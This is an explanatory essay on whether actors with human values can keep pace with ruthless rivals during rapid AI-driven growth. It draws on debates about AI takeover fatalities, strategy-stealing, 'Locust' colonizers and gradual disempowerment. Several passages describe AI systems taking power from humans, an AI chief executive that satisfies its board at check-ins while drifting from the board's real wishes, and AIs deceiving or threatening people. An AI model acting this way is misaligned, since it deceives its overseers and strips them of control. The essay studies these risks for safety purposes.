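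Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* looks at the cost in terms of time. It considers a world in which AI systems have seized power from humans and start a huge industrial expansion, which would kill everyone as a side effect unless the AIs took some trouble to prevent it. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Such a delay would cost well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach. Preserving Earth would cost more than keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would be cheaper again, at perhaps a trillionth. (Many people would not count that as keeping them alive.)

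An AI might not keep humans alive even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares leaving Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but would refuse to give. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly objected that a billionth of everything within reach might still be an entire galaxy, and that an AI that cares slightly about humans might care more about what it could do with a galaxy. The reply was that "slight caring" here means being willing to give up that billionth, and that humans often behave this way, since most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

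These objections matter a great deal if the winner is indifferent to people, but less for an actor with human values, which by definition wants to use resources to keep people alive and well. That actor needs to know whether doing so will make it lose to a competitor that doesn't. The estimate of a billionth can't be used to settle this, because it assumes that the resources will still be there when the expansion resumes.

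A delay is a much bigger disadvantage when rivals are expanding at the same time. Suppose two actors are the same size and their economies double every year. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up about 6% smaller than the other. If it pauses for a year, it ends up half the size. Forethought thinks that, at the limits of technology, output might double in weeks. If it doubled every month, even a one-month pause would leave the actor half its rival's size. So the delay that Redwood Research considers negligible for AIs that already control everything could put one competitor among several far behind.

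Redwood Research lists three cases in which slight concern for humans would not save them. In the first, several AIs that can't coordinate are in an industrial race, and sparing people would use a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. In the second, the AIs are very impatient, and in the third, they fail to act on such a small priority. Redwood estimates about a 20% chance that slight concern would be insufficient for any of these reasons.

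How long the expensive period lasts depends partly on how soon industry can leave Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that solar power for computers in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on the ground if launches cost about $250 per kilogram, down from roughly $1,500 now. At $50 per kilogram, orbital solar power would be cheaper than any current source on Earth. Cooling would be a minor expense. Without transformative AI, orbital data centers would probably be insignificant until 2030, but they could account for most new computing capacity during the 2030s. From then on, putting computers in orbit to avoid heating the planet might save money, though steel mills and mines would be harder to move.

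A takeoff could bring that date forward, since robots could build rockets too. Forethought suggests that a takeoff could also push the date back, because actors desperate to grow quickly may burn Earth's oil and gas before going to space. They would then be most tempted to wreck the climate in the years when falling behind was most dangerous, even though everyone could leave Earth alone a decade or two later without serious loss.

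An actor's losses in those years could become permanent. Forethought argues that a temporary lead would turn into a lasting one if countries claimed the solar system's resources in proportion to the size of their economies. An actor that paused for a year would then get one third of the solar system and its rival two thirds, which is a serious loss of relative power. But a third of the Sun's output is more than 700 million times the sunlight that Earth receives, so the actor could still give every human a very comfortable life if its rival left it in peace.

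## Whether agents with human values can copy the winning strategy

An actor with human values could avoid most of these disadvantages by competing exactly as its most ruthless rival does, then using what it gains to help people. Christiano had something like this in mind when he told Critch that preserving human values requires giving up very little efficiency, even over cosmological time. The plan works only if the actor can use every tactic its rival uses and still wants to help people once the competition is over.

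### Why earlier writers expected human values to lose

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modeled the colonization of space as a race. Small craft called seeds land near a star, build a colony from what they find there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty star system, so the first to arrive gets it. The colonies want different things and make their own decisions. After enough generations, the colonists at the leading edge will all descend from those that kept up the highest average speed. On average, only one of the seeds that a colony at the edge launches survives to found another colony.

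The values of most of the first colonists make little difference, because if a few colonies skip a festival to launch their seeds slightly sooner, their descendants eventually hold the frontier.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument about enjoyment in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People spend a lot of time on humor, love, art and dancing. These pastimes may have helped our ancestors survive and have children, but Bostrom saw no guarantee that they would always be an advantage. Once minds could copy themselves like software, those that worked without a break might multiply faster than those that stopped to enjoy anything. He thought only a single authority powerful enough to control how everyone else evolved could reliably prevent this.

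On this view, an actor with human values invests less than its rivals throughout the competition, and its share of the world shrinks with every doubling.

### Compete first, enjoy later

Carl Shulman answered in 2012 with a thought experiment. Two civilizations near each other start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also expand at close to maximum speed and wait to create happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies within range.

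Until that point, the Eudaimonians' probes have to carry instructions about what to do at the end. A probe already needs an artificial intelligence to guide it, star charts and a vast store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) in all. The extra instructions might increase the total by one part in a billion. Engines, fuel and factories could weigh far more than the memory, so Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow a probe by only a trillionth. When the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which light covers in less than four days. Stray meteorites and uneven gaps between stars would affect the result much more.

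If the Locusts are faster by only a trillionth, their advantage is too small for selection to matter, because probes can't travel far enough for the gap to become large. The universe is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster, so probes can reach only those within some billions of light-years. If there were no such limit, the gap would grow to a trillion light-years over a trillion trillion light-years of travel, and the Locusts would surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond them.

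The number of stops along the way also matters. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations, while long-range colonization takes only a few. Crossing 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations in hops of 10 light-years, but only 100 in hops of 100 million. If caring about happiness put a probe at a disadvantage of one part in ten thousand per generation, the figure in Critch's warning, the Eudaimonians would lose 1% over 100 generations and be eliminated over a billion. At Shulman's figure of one part in a trillion, they would lose only a tenth of a percent over a billion generations.

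A probe's instructions also have to stay intact during the journey. Living things mutate, and a mutant that no longer valued happiness could take over the frontier. But computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors. Suppose a probe keeps three copies of its instructions and uses the version that at least two share. If radiation has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting any given bit in one copy, the chance that two copies are corrupted at that bit is about three in a trillion.

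One difference between the two civilizations before the end is how readily they burn resources to expand. Locusts behind the frontier would burn everything they had to help it move faster, perhaps dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of reaching it. The Eudaimonians would burn resources only while this gained them more than it used up. Shulman expected such burning to achieve less as the universe filled up and fewer places remained to race for, so the Eudaimonians could cut back greatly well before the last star systems were settled.

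Hanson commented that a group with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the unburned resources. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and use only star systems that had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that, fortunately, the problem was to program self-control into a probe, not to find a human with that much patience.

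Somebody still has to program the probes this way before they leave. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the mix of personalities among our descendants in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Shulman's argument shows that patient colonists could keep up with Locusts, but not how many colonists will be patient.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

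*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies similar reasoning to a world that humans share with unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't want what people want. Christiano assumed that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it, as with money in the bank but not a factory that can make only paperclips.

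The term "strategy-stealing" comes from mathematics. In some board games, an extra piece can never hurt the player who owns it. If the second player in such a game had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move, then follow that strategy as if they were the second player, and win. Both players can't win, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

In Christiano's version, unaligned AI starts with 1% of all resources, and 99 groups of humans start with 1% each. If every group is as good at gaining influence as the AI, nothing distinguishes the AI from any of them, so each should expect to end up with 1% of the future. Humans together should therefore expect to keep 99%. Christiano credited this argument to the researcher Jessica Taylor, who later recalled getting it from him.

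The groups can use their own AI that plans equally well, so they don't have to watch the opposing AI and copy its moves, which would always leave them one step behind. The argument holds only if one side's gain is always another's loss, so that the shares add up to a fixed total, and if every tactic the opposing AI can use is also open to the humans.

Christiano didn't think this was strictly true, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. He considered failure to align AI the most important. If every sufficiently smart AI wanted to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips.

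Several other problems would remain even if AI did what its owners wanted. Humans are fragile, so an AI that didn't need them could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems people rely on. Machines also depend on complicated infrastructure, which Christiano noted could make them more fragile than humans. A rival could also persuade people to want different things. People might accept physical isolation for their own safety, but they would find it much harder to stop talking to one another. Some ideals may be easier to spread than others, and groups with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to cooperate.

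Threats are particularly hard to copy. A group with 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. Those who hold the other 99% can't credibly make the same threat if they care about what would be destroyed. An actor could match its rival's investment rate and still lose a great deal to such threats.

In the end, Christiano thought the assumption was close enough to the truth to serve as a starting point. He also noted that a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful instead of copying it, an option the argument leaves out.

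### A loss that happens once, or every year

The last item on Christiano's list, that people care about things other than the distant future, is the closest to his later argument with Critch. If an AI with 1% of all resources devotes everything to influencing the future, and humans devote only a tenth of their resources to it, the AI contributes about 9% of the total. Christiano said it wouldn't be too surprising if the AI ended up with 10% of the influence. He called this a one-time advantage that left the basic dynamics unchanged, and thought a majority might regain the lost influence, for instance by taxing savers.

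In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai called this "too glib". After enough thought, people might conclude that they should have cared much more about the long term. In that case, even a single loss could deprive them of much of the universe's potential value.

In Christiano's example, the single loss is fairly small, because humans still have about 91% of the influence. The size of the loss depends heavily on their starting share. If humans and the AI each began with half of all resources, the same preference for the present would leave humans with only 9%.

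The loss also happens only once if people set aside a tenth of their wealth for the future and reinvest everything it earns. If they instead consume nine tenths of their income every year, the loss compounds. By the time the AI's wealth had grown 10,000-fold, theirs would have grown only about 2.5-fold, and an AI that started with 1% would own nearly 98% of everything. Christiano replied to Wei Dai that he was also worried that people might not understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI would give them new opportunities to ruin it. He did not defend the idea that the loss was harmless. He was particularly concerned that people would give their resources to some unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and said this probably belonged on his list. Critch later similarly predicted that some people would willingly go along with industrial dehumanization.

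Wei Dai also objected that users who make strategic mistakes will hold back an AI that does what they want in the short term. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may see that your opponent is getting into better positions, but you can't do the same unless you let a program of your own choose all your moves. Christiano replied that the user's wishes could be broader, closer to "make me money, and then make sure I stay in control of it", which leaves the planning to the AI. This answers the objection if the user can tell whether they are still in control, or if the AI can judge it correctly for them.

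### Rivals that would rather burn the prize

In the 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, considered what could still go wrong after people had solved the technical problem of alignment. He distinguished two kinds of problem. In an arms race between ordinary rivals, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an enforceable agreement would help both. Other rivals gain an advantage from their values, and an agreement that removed that advantage would leave them worse off.

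An AI that wants to make paperclips would compete just as an actor with human values would, and make paperclips only at the end. Both would agree not to burn galaxies along the way, because each has a use for them. A Locust wants to burn galaxies and move on, so it might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and it would refuse any deal to stop. It would also enjoy an arms race. Critch's power-maximizers, which have no plan for their resources except to acquire more, sound a lot like Locusts, so his argument depends on this kind of failure.

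We can see how much a Locust's wastefulness helps it by adapting a small model from Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. (A consequentialist judges actions only by their results.) Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns an amount c of its own half, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. Player A therefore ends up with

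(0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B).

If both players want to keep as much as possible, each burns a quarter of a galaxy and finishes with three quarters. They could each have had a whole galaxy if they had agreed not to race.

Suppose player B is a Locust that cares only about taking new territory and burns its whole half. Player A does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy. It gets 29% of the second galaxy and finishes with 0.59 of a galaxy instead of 0.75. If the Locust then burns everything it has won to compete for a third galaxy, and again for a fourth, it takes 84% of the third and 92% of the fourth, as long as player A looks only one galaxy ahead. Player A never drops below 0.59, because it burns less and less on contests it can't win.

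These figures hold only if burning more resources wins more territory. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in a reply to Wei Dai's post. He thought a tiny fraction of a civilization's resources could send out an enormous number of probes at almost the maximum speed. Relativity supports his point about speed. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy but makes a probe less than 1% faster. Going from there to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and adds less than a tenth of a percent.

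Wei Dai answered that a civilization could use up its resources on more ships instead, including warships. Another participant, who had spent some time studying the question, pointed out that Hanson's papers don't estimate the fraction of resources a race would destroy, which could be less than a millionth. They had once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of a galaxy, but now put the chance at about 30%.

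Carlsmith admitted that choosing Locusts as the example was "a little cheat-sy". For almost any set of values, you can invent a competitor with an advantage over it, but the real world may never produce that competitor, which is some reason for hope. An audience member said that no Locusts exist yet and that the first ones would probably be only partly Locusts. Carlsmith replied that there would still be pressure toward more extreme versions. For example, a company that starts to value market share for its own sake has taken a small step in that direction.

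### Scruples, frailty and caution

A rival doesn't have to be a Locust to do things a decent actor won't. Carlsmith's example is a paperclip maximizer that is willing to lie, cheat and steal. The most competitive strategy might also involve tyranny or a great deal of suffering, and an actor that copied it would then cause the harm it wanted to prevent. Carlsmith noted that liberal societies have done well for about a century, which is a short time to test every possible way of organizing a state.

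How much such scruples handicap an agent depends on how often theft and deceit would benefit it. Both can backfire, since others don't want to trade with a known cheat. Another member of Carlsmith's audience asked whether some of these handicaps might hurt bad actors as much as good ones, and Carlsmith agreed that they might. A rival could have its own moral rules or vulnerable people to protect.

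Time spent on reflection is another possible handicap. An actor that rushes ahead may beat one that stops to work out what it values, even if the one that rushes makes mistakes by its own standards. Rivals that don't mind their values changing can also save the resources needed to keep those values stable. A commenter on the talk worried about a race to launch space probes, which would disadvantage anyone who wanted to think first.

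Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* uses a small game to show how a cautious player can lose to a reckless one. At most one of the two players, A and B, can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and a loss for both at 0. B also values A's victory at 0, but A values B's victory at 2. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and otherwise makes both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

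Player B would press the button, because 60% of 3 is 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. So if A passes, A can expect only 60% of 2, or 1.2. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders.

Player A had the same button and the first chance to press it, but it lost because it had more to lose from mutual ruin. It surrendered only because it found B's victory tolerable. If B were a Locust and A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, A would press the button. In this game, then, caution puts an actor at the greatest disadvantage when its rival is nearly acceptable, which makes the defeat less serious.

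### Whether distance protects the defender

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least from Locusts, although he was frightened of the powers that might be needed to enforce them. A commenter on the talk thought he had overestimated the danger, and put the chance that conflict in space would favor the defender at about 80%. On this estimate, ignoring Locusts altogether would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation.

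The commenter reasoned that things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly. Whoever gets to a star first can use a small part of its resources for defenses, and an attacker would have to send far more to overcome them. The commenter also gave a major counterargument, which is that the most efficient structures in space may be huge and unable to dodge, making them easy targets. An attacker might also be able to start a destructive chain reaction, such as by making a star explode. The worst possibility is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space itself drops into a lower energy state and destroys everything within reach. The commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that advanced agents could cause it. Carlsmith was surprised by how confidently people told him that war in space favors the defender.

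Even a strong defense protects only what an actor already has. In the model with two galaxies, nobody could attack player A's existing territory, but the Locust still took most of what was unclaimed. So Shulman's argument that patient colonists can travel almost as fast as Locusts still matters even if defense is easy.

### What carries over to the first years

The Eudaimonians' probes carry nobody who needs to eat. A government in the third year of a takeoff can postpone building new homes for its millions of citizens, but it has to keep feeding them. Christiano considered the extreme option of putting people in cold storage and reviving them later. He thought this was workable, but he expected most people to be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary, and he thought we almost certainly won't have to live in one.

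The early loss from having human values is therefore much greater than a trillionth. Even keeping everyone out of the deepest poverty would take about 3% of the world's capital when output doubles every year, or 30 billion times Shulman's figure. That is still a small one-time loss, and an actor that otherwise matched its rival could tolerate it. If returns were low, the loss would be too large to make up by copying the rival's later moves.

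If all that matters is how much each actor saves, the early stage gives selection little time to work, as Shulman's argument requires, because ten-thousand-fold growth is only about 13 doublings. Hanson's model also fits Earth poorly at first, because most farms, mines and ports already have owners whose property is protected by courts. A faster-growing company usually has to buy them and can't claim them just by arriving first. This would change if actors could seize territory or race to claim what nobody owns.

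Locusts have less of an advantage early on too. When capital doubles every year, each robot that a Locust wastes today would have been two next year. A Locust that looks ahead would therefore burn very little and behave much like any other full reinvestor. Its wastefulness helps it only when it can win a prize by burning more than the prize is worth to anyone else. Carlsmith's argument about Locusts therefore supports Critch more at a distant frontier than in the first years of a takeoff, unless those years include a war or a land grab.

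Error correction is harder to carry over. A probe can keep copying the same program for billions of years, but AI companies keep training new models, and training doesn't copy the old model's goal to the new one. Backups protect a goal from damage but don't stop a slightly different goal from replacing it. The values of a company or state can also change when people retire, lose elections or sell their shares.

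Distance provides little protection either. Rivals on Earth share an atmosphere, and a missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, so the commenter's 80% is very weak evidence about conflict during a takeoff.

The patience that Hanson asked for may be the hardest to find. Shulman's idea of programming it into a probe can't be relied on early in a takeoff, because human shareholders and voters still make many of the decisions. They would have to accept low consumption for years while the economy around them grew enormously. They would also have to trust whoever invested for them, even though, like the board members in Critch's production web, they might be unable to tell whether the promised benefits would ever come. People might reasonably insist on some of the benefits early, even if this slowed growth, as evidence that they still had some control.

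## Speed, oversight and delegation as sources of advantage

Staying in control of a fast-growing company or country takes time as well as money. An actor with human values can save as much as its most ruthless rival, spend almost nothing on its people, and still fall behind because it waits for humans to approve what its machines propose. Critch's strongest argument for a large early advantage rests on this lost time, so Christiano's figures on saving don't rebut it. Critch made the argument through two stories, one about a company's board and the other about two rival powers.

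### The board that stops checking

The first story starts with an automated chief executive that serves its board well. The directors meet it regularly for what Critch called "alignment check-ins", where they correct it if its decisions have strayed from what they want. They eventually notice that the meetings slow the company down and that faster competitors are gaining on it, so they tell the chief executive to consult them less often. It may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Other boards do the same, although each wishes the rest would stop.

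The directors approve every cut in oversight, and the chief executive does what they ask. But it now makes more trade-offs that they would have rejected at a meeting, and they are less likely to find out about them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect similar pressure across the whole economy. Their paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes how humans could slowly lose influence over markets, culture and governments without a sudden AI takeover. They argue that AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and supply chains, so companies that keep strict human oversight will probably suffer a "significant competitive disadvantage" and may not survive. They also expect companies to prefer AI workers because software is cheap to copy, never tires, and comes without minimum wages or payroll taxes. These advantages of AI workers matter less here, since an owner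 who cares about people can use AI workers too. Strict oversight could put a human-values actor behind its rivals, but neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues estimated how far.

The overseers' salaries should be a minor expense. In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, one participant imagined two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. The first pays half of it to a human and the other half for five AI workers, while the second buys ten AI workers. If every worker, human or AI, produces the same amount, the second company produces two thirds more. But the gap is that large mostly because the first company is so small. If it had a thousand AI workers at the same price, one human supervisor would add only half a percent to its costs. The time the machines spend waiting for the supervisor's answer doesn't shrink in the same way.

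### What waiting costs

Suppose an actor stops growing for a time d, while a rival of the same size keeps doubling every T. When the actor starts growing again, its size as a fraction of the rival's is

2^(−d/T).

This formula gives the earlier figures for a one-month pause, a loss of 6% at one doubling a year and 50% at one doubling a month. For a one-week pause, the losses are 1.3% at the slower rate and 15% at the faster one.

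When growth is faster, supporting people takes a smaller share of an actor's capital, but the actor loses more growth by waiting for them. People don't read reports or hold meetings any faster when the economy is doubling every month.

Check-ins also recur. The table covers an actor that would grow as fast as its rival but has to pause during each doubling. It shows how many times larger the rival is once the rival has grown 10,000-fold.

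| Waiting time per doubling | Rival doubles every year | Rival doubles every month | Rival doubles every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.03 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| One week | 1.2 | 5.6 | 100 |
| One month | 2.0 | 100 | 1,800 |

Binder estimates that an automated economy would double about once a year, which puts it in the first column. At that rate, waiting a week per doubling does less damage than saving 95% instead of 99% in Christiano's example. Waiting about six weeks per doubling would cut an actor's growth rate by a tenth, which does the same damage as earning a tenth less on its wealth and leaves it 2.5 times smaller than its rival. Critch's "quickly" fits the other two columns much better, but growth that fast, if it is possible at all, would probably come after the early period he had in mind.

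The table is pessimistic in assuming that everything stops while humans deliberate, since most factories would keep running. If nine tenths of an actor's growth continued during a month of waiting, and its rival doubled every month, the rival would end up 2.3 times larger instead of 100 times. Directors can also approve general policies instead of individual deals, review a sample of decisions afterwards, or have a second AI do most of the checking.

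In some fields, though, the formula understates the disadvantage of delay, because the slower actor loses the whole opportunity, however little growth it would have missed in that time. A trader who needs a minute to approve a price will lose the best trades to one who needs a second, even in an economy that isn't growing. The same could be true of missile defense, or of bidding for the last good site for a power plant.

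Selfish owners need oversight too. A billionaire who cares about nobody else still wants to know that his AI systems are enriching him and not someone else. So if oversight is a large burden, the advantage goes to actors that don't mind who ends up controlling the wealth, and many greedy people are at the same disadvantage as kind ones. This narrows Critch's case but also makes it more alarming, because the winners might not include any humans.

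### Whether the chief executive is simply misaligned

Christiano didn't think the story showed that human values are a disadvantage. In his view, a chief executive that keeps its board happy at each meeting while drifting further from what the board really wants is a standard example of a misaligned AI. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and returns them only if you check every day. The daily checks slow everything down, but you need them only because the person is a thief.

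An aligned AI chief executive could skip the meetings and, like Shulman's colonists, compete at full speed now and spend later. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, argues that an owner can let an AI make as much money as possible without oversight and still own the money. Competition rewards quick decisions, but it isn't clear that it also rewards owners for giving the proceeds away.

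Critch accepted calling the chief executive misaligned, though he preferred "imperfectly aligned", but he still thought competition explained why the directors had accepted the imperfection. Another commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were picturing different check-ins. If a small team can correct the AI in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, as Critch thought. If the correction takes a large part of the human effort that went into training the AI, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but still become too great a competitive disadvantage.

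As a rough estimate, if easy check-ins add two days of waiting per doubling, a company would be about 5% smaller than its rival after 10,000-fold growth if the rival doubled every year. If the rival doubled every month, it would end up 1.8 times as large as the company. Easy check-ins therefore become a serious handicap only when growth is extremely fast or decisions can't wait. At slower speeds, Critch's argument depends on hard check-ins, and then Christiano can reasonably say that the problem is the AI.

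His reply leaves out the expense of finding out whether the AI is aligned. A participant in the debate about gradual disempowerment expected good evidence of this to remain extremely expensive even after researchers had solved the technical problem. It would be irresponsible to trust an AI without such evidence, but people who trusted theirs because it seemed fine would get to market first. Careful owners would face these faster rivals even if the rivals' AIs turned out to be disloyal, because a company would go on competing after its owners lost control of it.

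### A subculture that rivals copy

In Critch's second story, two rival powers, A and B, both want to preserve human values, but a power-maximizing subculture, A′, grows inside A so subtly that the two powers' leaders never meet to regulate it. A′ gradually comes to dominate public debate in A, and by the time its automated companies have made A strong enough to threaten B, A's leaders have little power left to suppress it. B responds by letting a similar subculture, B′, develop. In both places, power passes to people who don't much mind whether humanity survives, until they too lose control, even though their AI obeys them the whole time.

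This leaves Christiano's question of why A′ pulls ahead in the first place. An owner's indifference to people doesn't make an automated factory more productive, and B's citizens could build the same factory and use the profits for something better. Christiano suggested that A′ might be willing to use misaligned AI while B refused, but Critch had said that the AI was aligned with the members of A′. Critch answered that people in B would often copy A′ or invest in it. Christiano agreed that A′ would have an advantage from then on, but this didn't explain how A′ had become worth copying. Critch added that A′ would have a reason to deceive its imitators about where this was leading.

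If A′ drops human approval and B keeps it, the time B loses could provide the missing explanation. The steps could be as small as Critch imagined. If relaxing one rule leaves B with 99% of A's growth rate, A ends up about 10% larger than B after growing 10,000-fold. Relaxing ten such rules would make A about 2.5 times as large as B. These small gains take many doublings to add up, and a gap that size would be visible in economic statistics long before then, so B's leaders would almost certainly notice it, though they might well miss its cause.

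B's decision to copy A′ matters more than the gap between them. Once B has copied A′, the two powers grow at the same rate again and neither has won, but people have lost influence in both. A′ can cause this without outgrowing the rest of the world, as long as it frightens B's leaders into imitating it. A tiny advantage could be enough for that if they overestimate it, or if they expect a war that the slightly stronger side would win. If they knew the advantage was tiny, they could refuse to copy A′ and lose very little.

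Rivals don't always copy the worst behavior, either. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch himself cited policy research finding that industries have also raced to the top or the middle on safety, and that competition is likely to work differently across industries. An airline that crashes planes loses customers, but Critch's story depends on industries where a company can neglect people for years without a comparable penalty.

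### Cheaper coordination among the like-minded

Critch also expected A′ and B′ to cooperate easily, because maximizing power or production is a simple aim they share. Human values are harder to express and bargain over. This part of his case draws on Wei Dai's argument about uniform values.

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) predicts that companies staffed by copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would grow far larger than today's. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, but they also employ more people who want different things. Employees hide information, chase promotions and need supervision, and the resulting costs, which limit companies' growth, rise faster than the number of employees. Most of these costs would disappear if all the workers were copies of an AI that wanted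 what the chief executive wanted, since the copies could get the truth by asking one another. Dai also thought that a country could outcompete others by putting its whole economy under one AGI.

Part of the gain would come from mergers between monopolies in different industries. Suppose one company is the only maker of a part that costs $20 to produce, and another is the only maker of the machine that uses it and has no other costs. Customers would take 100 machines if they were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. If each company sets its price to maximize its own profit, the part sells for $60 and the machine for $80. Customers buy 20 machines, and the companies earn $1,200 between them. A merged company would charge $60 for the machine, sell 40 and earn $1,600, which is a third more profit.

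Rohin Shah, summarizing the argument for an AI alignment newsletter, doubted that conflicting values were the main problem in large companies. In his experience, employees could want the company to succeed and still not understand its plan, because the plan was so big and complicated. Dai replied that a company could let its divisions run almost independently and have its chief executive step in only when coordination offered an unusual gain. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger cost. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, partly because Robin Hanson had said that people with identical values might still coordinate badly. Dai also recalled that many intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory.

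Shah also asked what would make a less efficient country disappear. Dai answered that it wouldn't disappear without a war, but would control a shrinking share of the world's resources and have less say in the future. So this argument, like the one about saving, depends on how much faster the efficient country grows, and Dai gave no figure for that.

Even if the effect is large, the advantage comes from agreement, not from indifference to humans. A company whose AI workers all share one owner's wish to see people flourish saves just as much as a company whose workers want only growth. Actors with many principals who want different things, such as democracies, are at a disadvantage, but a kind dictator wouldn't be. That is a serious problem for anyone who thinks people should share control over the future, but it is a different problem from the one Christiano called tiny.

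It is also doubtful that the argument applies to A′ and B′. Christiano asked why the American and Chinese widget industries would help each other to make more widgets. An American firm that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the generous firm. Selling them would also benefit the United States. The firms that survive in the production web pursue their own profit, so they have no shared goal.

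Critch correctly replied that automated companies might agree to charge each other less. In the example of the machine, the two companies could share an extra $400 without merging or having any values in common. But a company that served its shareholders faithfully would sign the same deal, so good bargaining gives the power-maximizers no advantage over it. Critch also claimed that the parts of a company that bargain best would be the fastest and simplest ones, and that these would represent people less faithfully than the whole company had. How faithfully they would represent people depends on how well the owners can supervise fast negotiators, which is again the problem of check-ins.

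### From a faster rival to industrial dehumanization

Critch took this argument further in his October 2024 forecast of industrial dehumanization. He assigned a 50% risk to this process and expected four fifths of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040, when people would give up control. The last humans would then die in the following decade from pollution, lack of resources or war.

If the people who go along with the process had to outgrow everyone else, we can work out how large an advantage they would need. Suppose their share of wealth matches the 1% to 10% of humanity that Critch expected them to be, and everyone else's wealth doubles every year from 2030 to 2040. To own half of all wealth by 2040, a group that starts with 1% would have to double its wealth about every seven months, and one that starts with 10% about every nine months. Human-values actors would then be losing 40% of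 their potential growth to overhead throughout the decade in the first case, and 24% in the second. Overhead would have to delay each doubling by about five months or three months respectively, which is far longer than a few board meetings would take.

The group could succeed with a smaller advantage if others copied it, as B copies A′, or if it could ruin the climate without owning half of everything. One reader objected that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. In this reader's view, the difficulty is getting them to agree that extinction is coming, and AI might help with that, especially if the process takes years. Another reader thought that technology advanced enough to end humanity so soon would probably kill people more directly, through an accident or deliberate use. Critch answered that his 50% applied only if humans had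 not already lost control of an AI.

A long decline also gives people time to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for counting only the feedback that makes things worse and leaving out the strikes, protests and political conflicts that might slow the process down. This matters because a modest advantage becomes large only if it compounds without interruption. But resistance could also widen the gap if protesters slow automation in one country and not in its rival. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds under different political regimes.

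Kulveit disputed the idea that owners will keep the proceeds if they leave the work to AI. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the money is spent. AI systems might likewise serve an institution while its nominal owners only sign papers. Another commenter answered that English kings lost power through civil war, an execution and a series of revolts, not by neglecting their paperwork. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says everyone could lose power even with aligned AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

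### One delay or many

A participant in the debate about gradual disempowerment also proposed a simple model of the disagreement. Two groups of humans compete, each with its own AI. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B asks for the same thing, but only if its humans are sure to stay in charge. The participant predicted that group A would survive but that its humans would no longer be in power.

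Adding a condition can never make group B stronger, so group A should do at least as well. The model doesn't measure how much better group A does, and its claim that only the more powerful group survives is an assumption. Another participant questioned that assumption and asked whether group B would lose a little power every week or only once. This participant thought a month of extra work might give group B a 50% chance of building an AI it could trust from then on. If the groups grew side by side and doubled every year, the month's delay would leave group B 6% behind.

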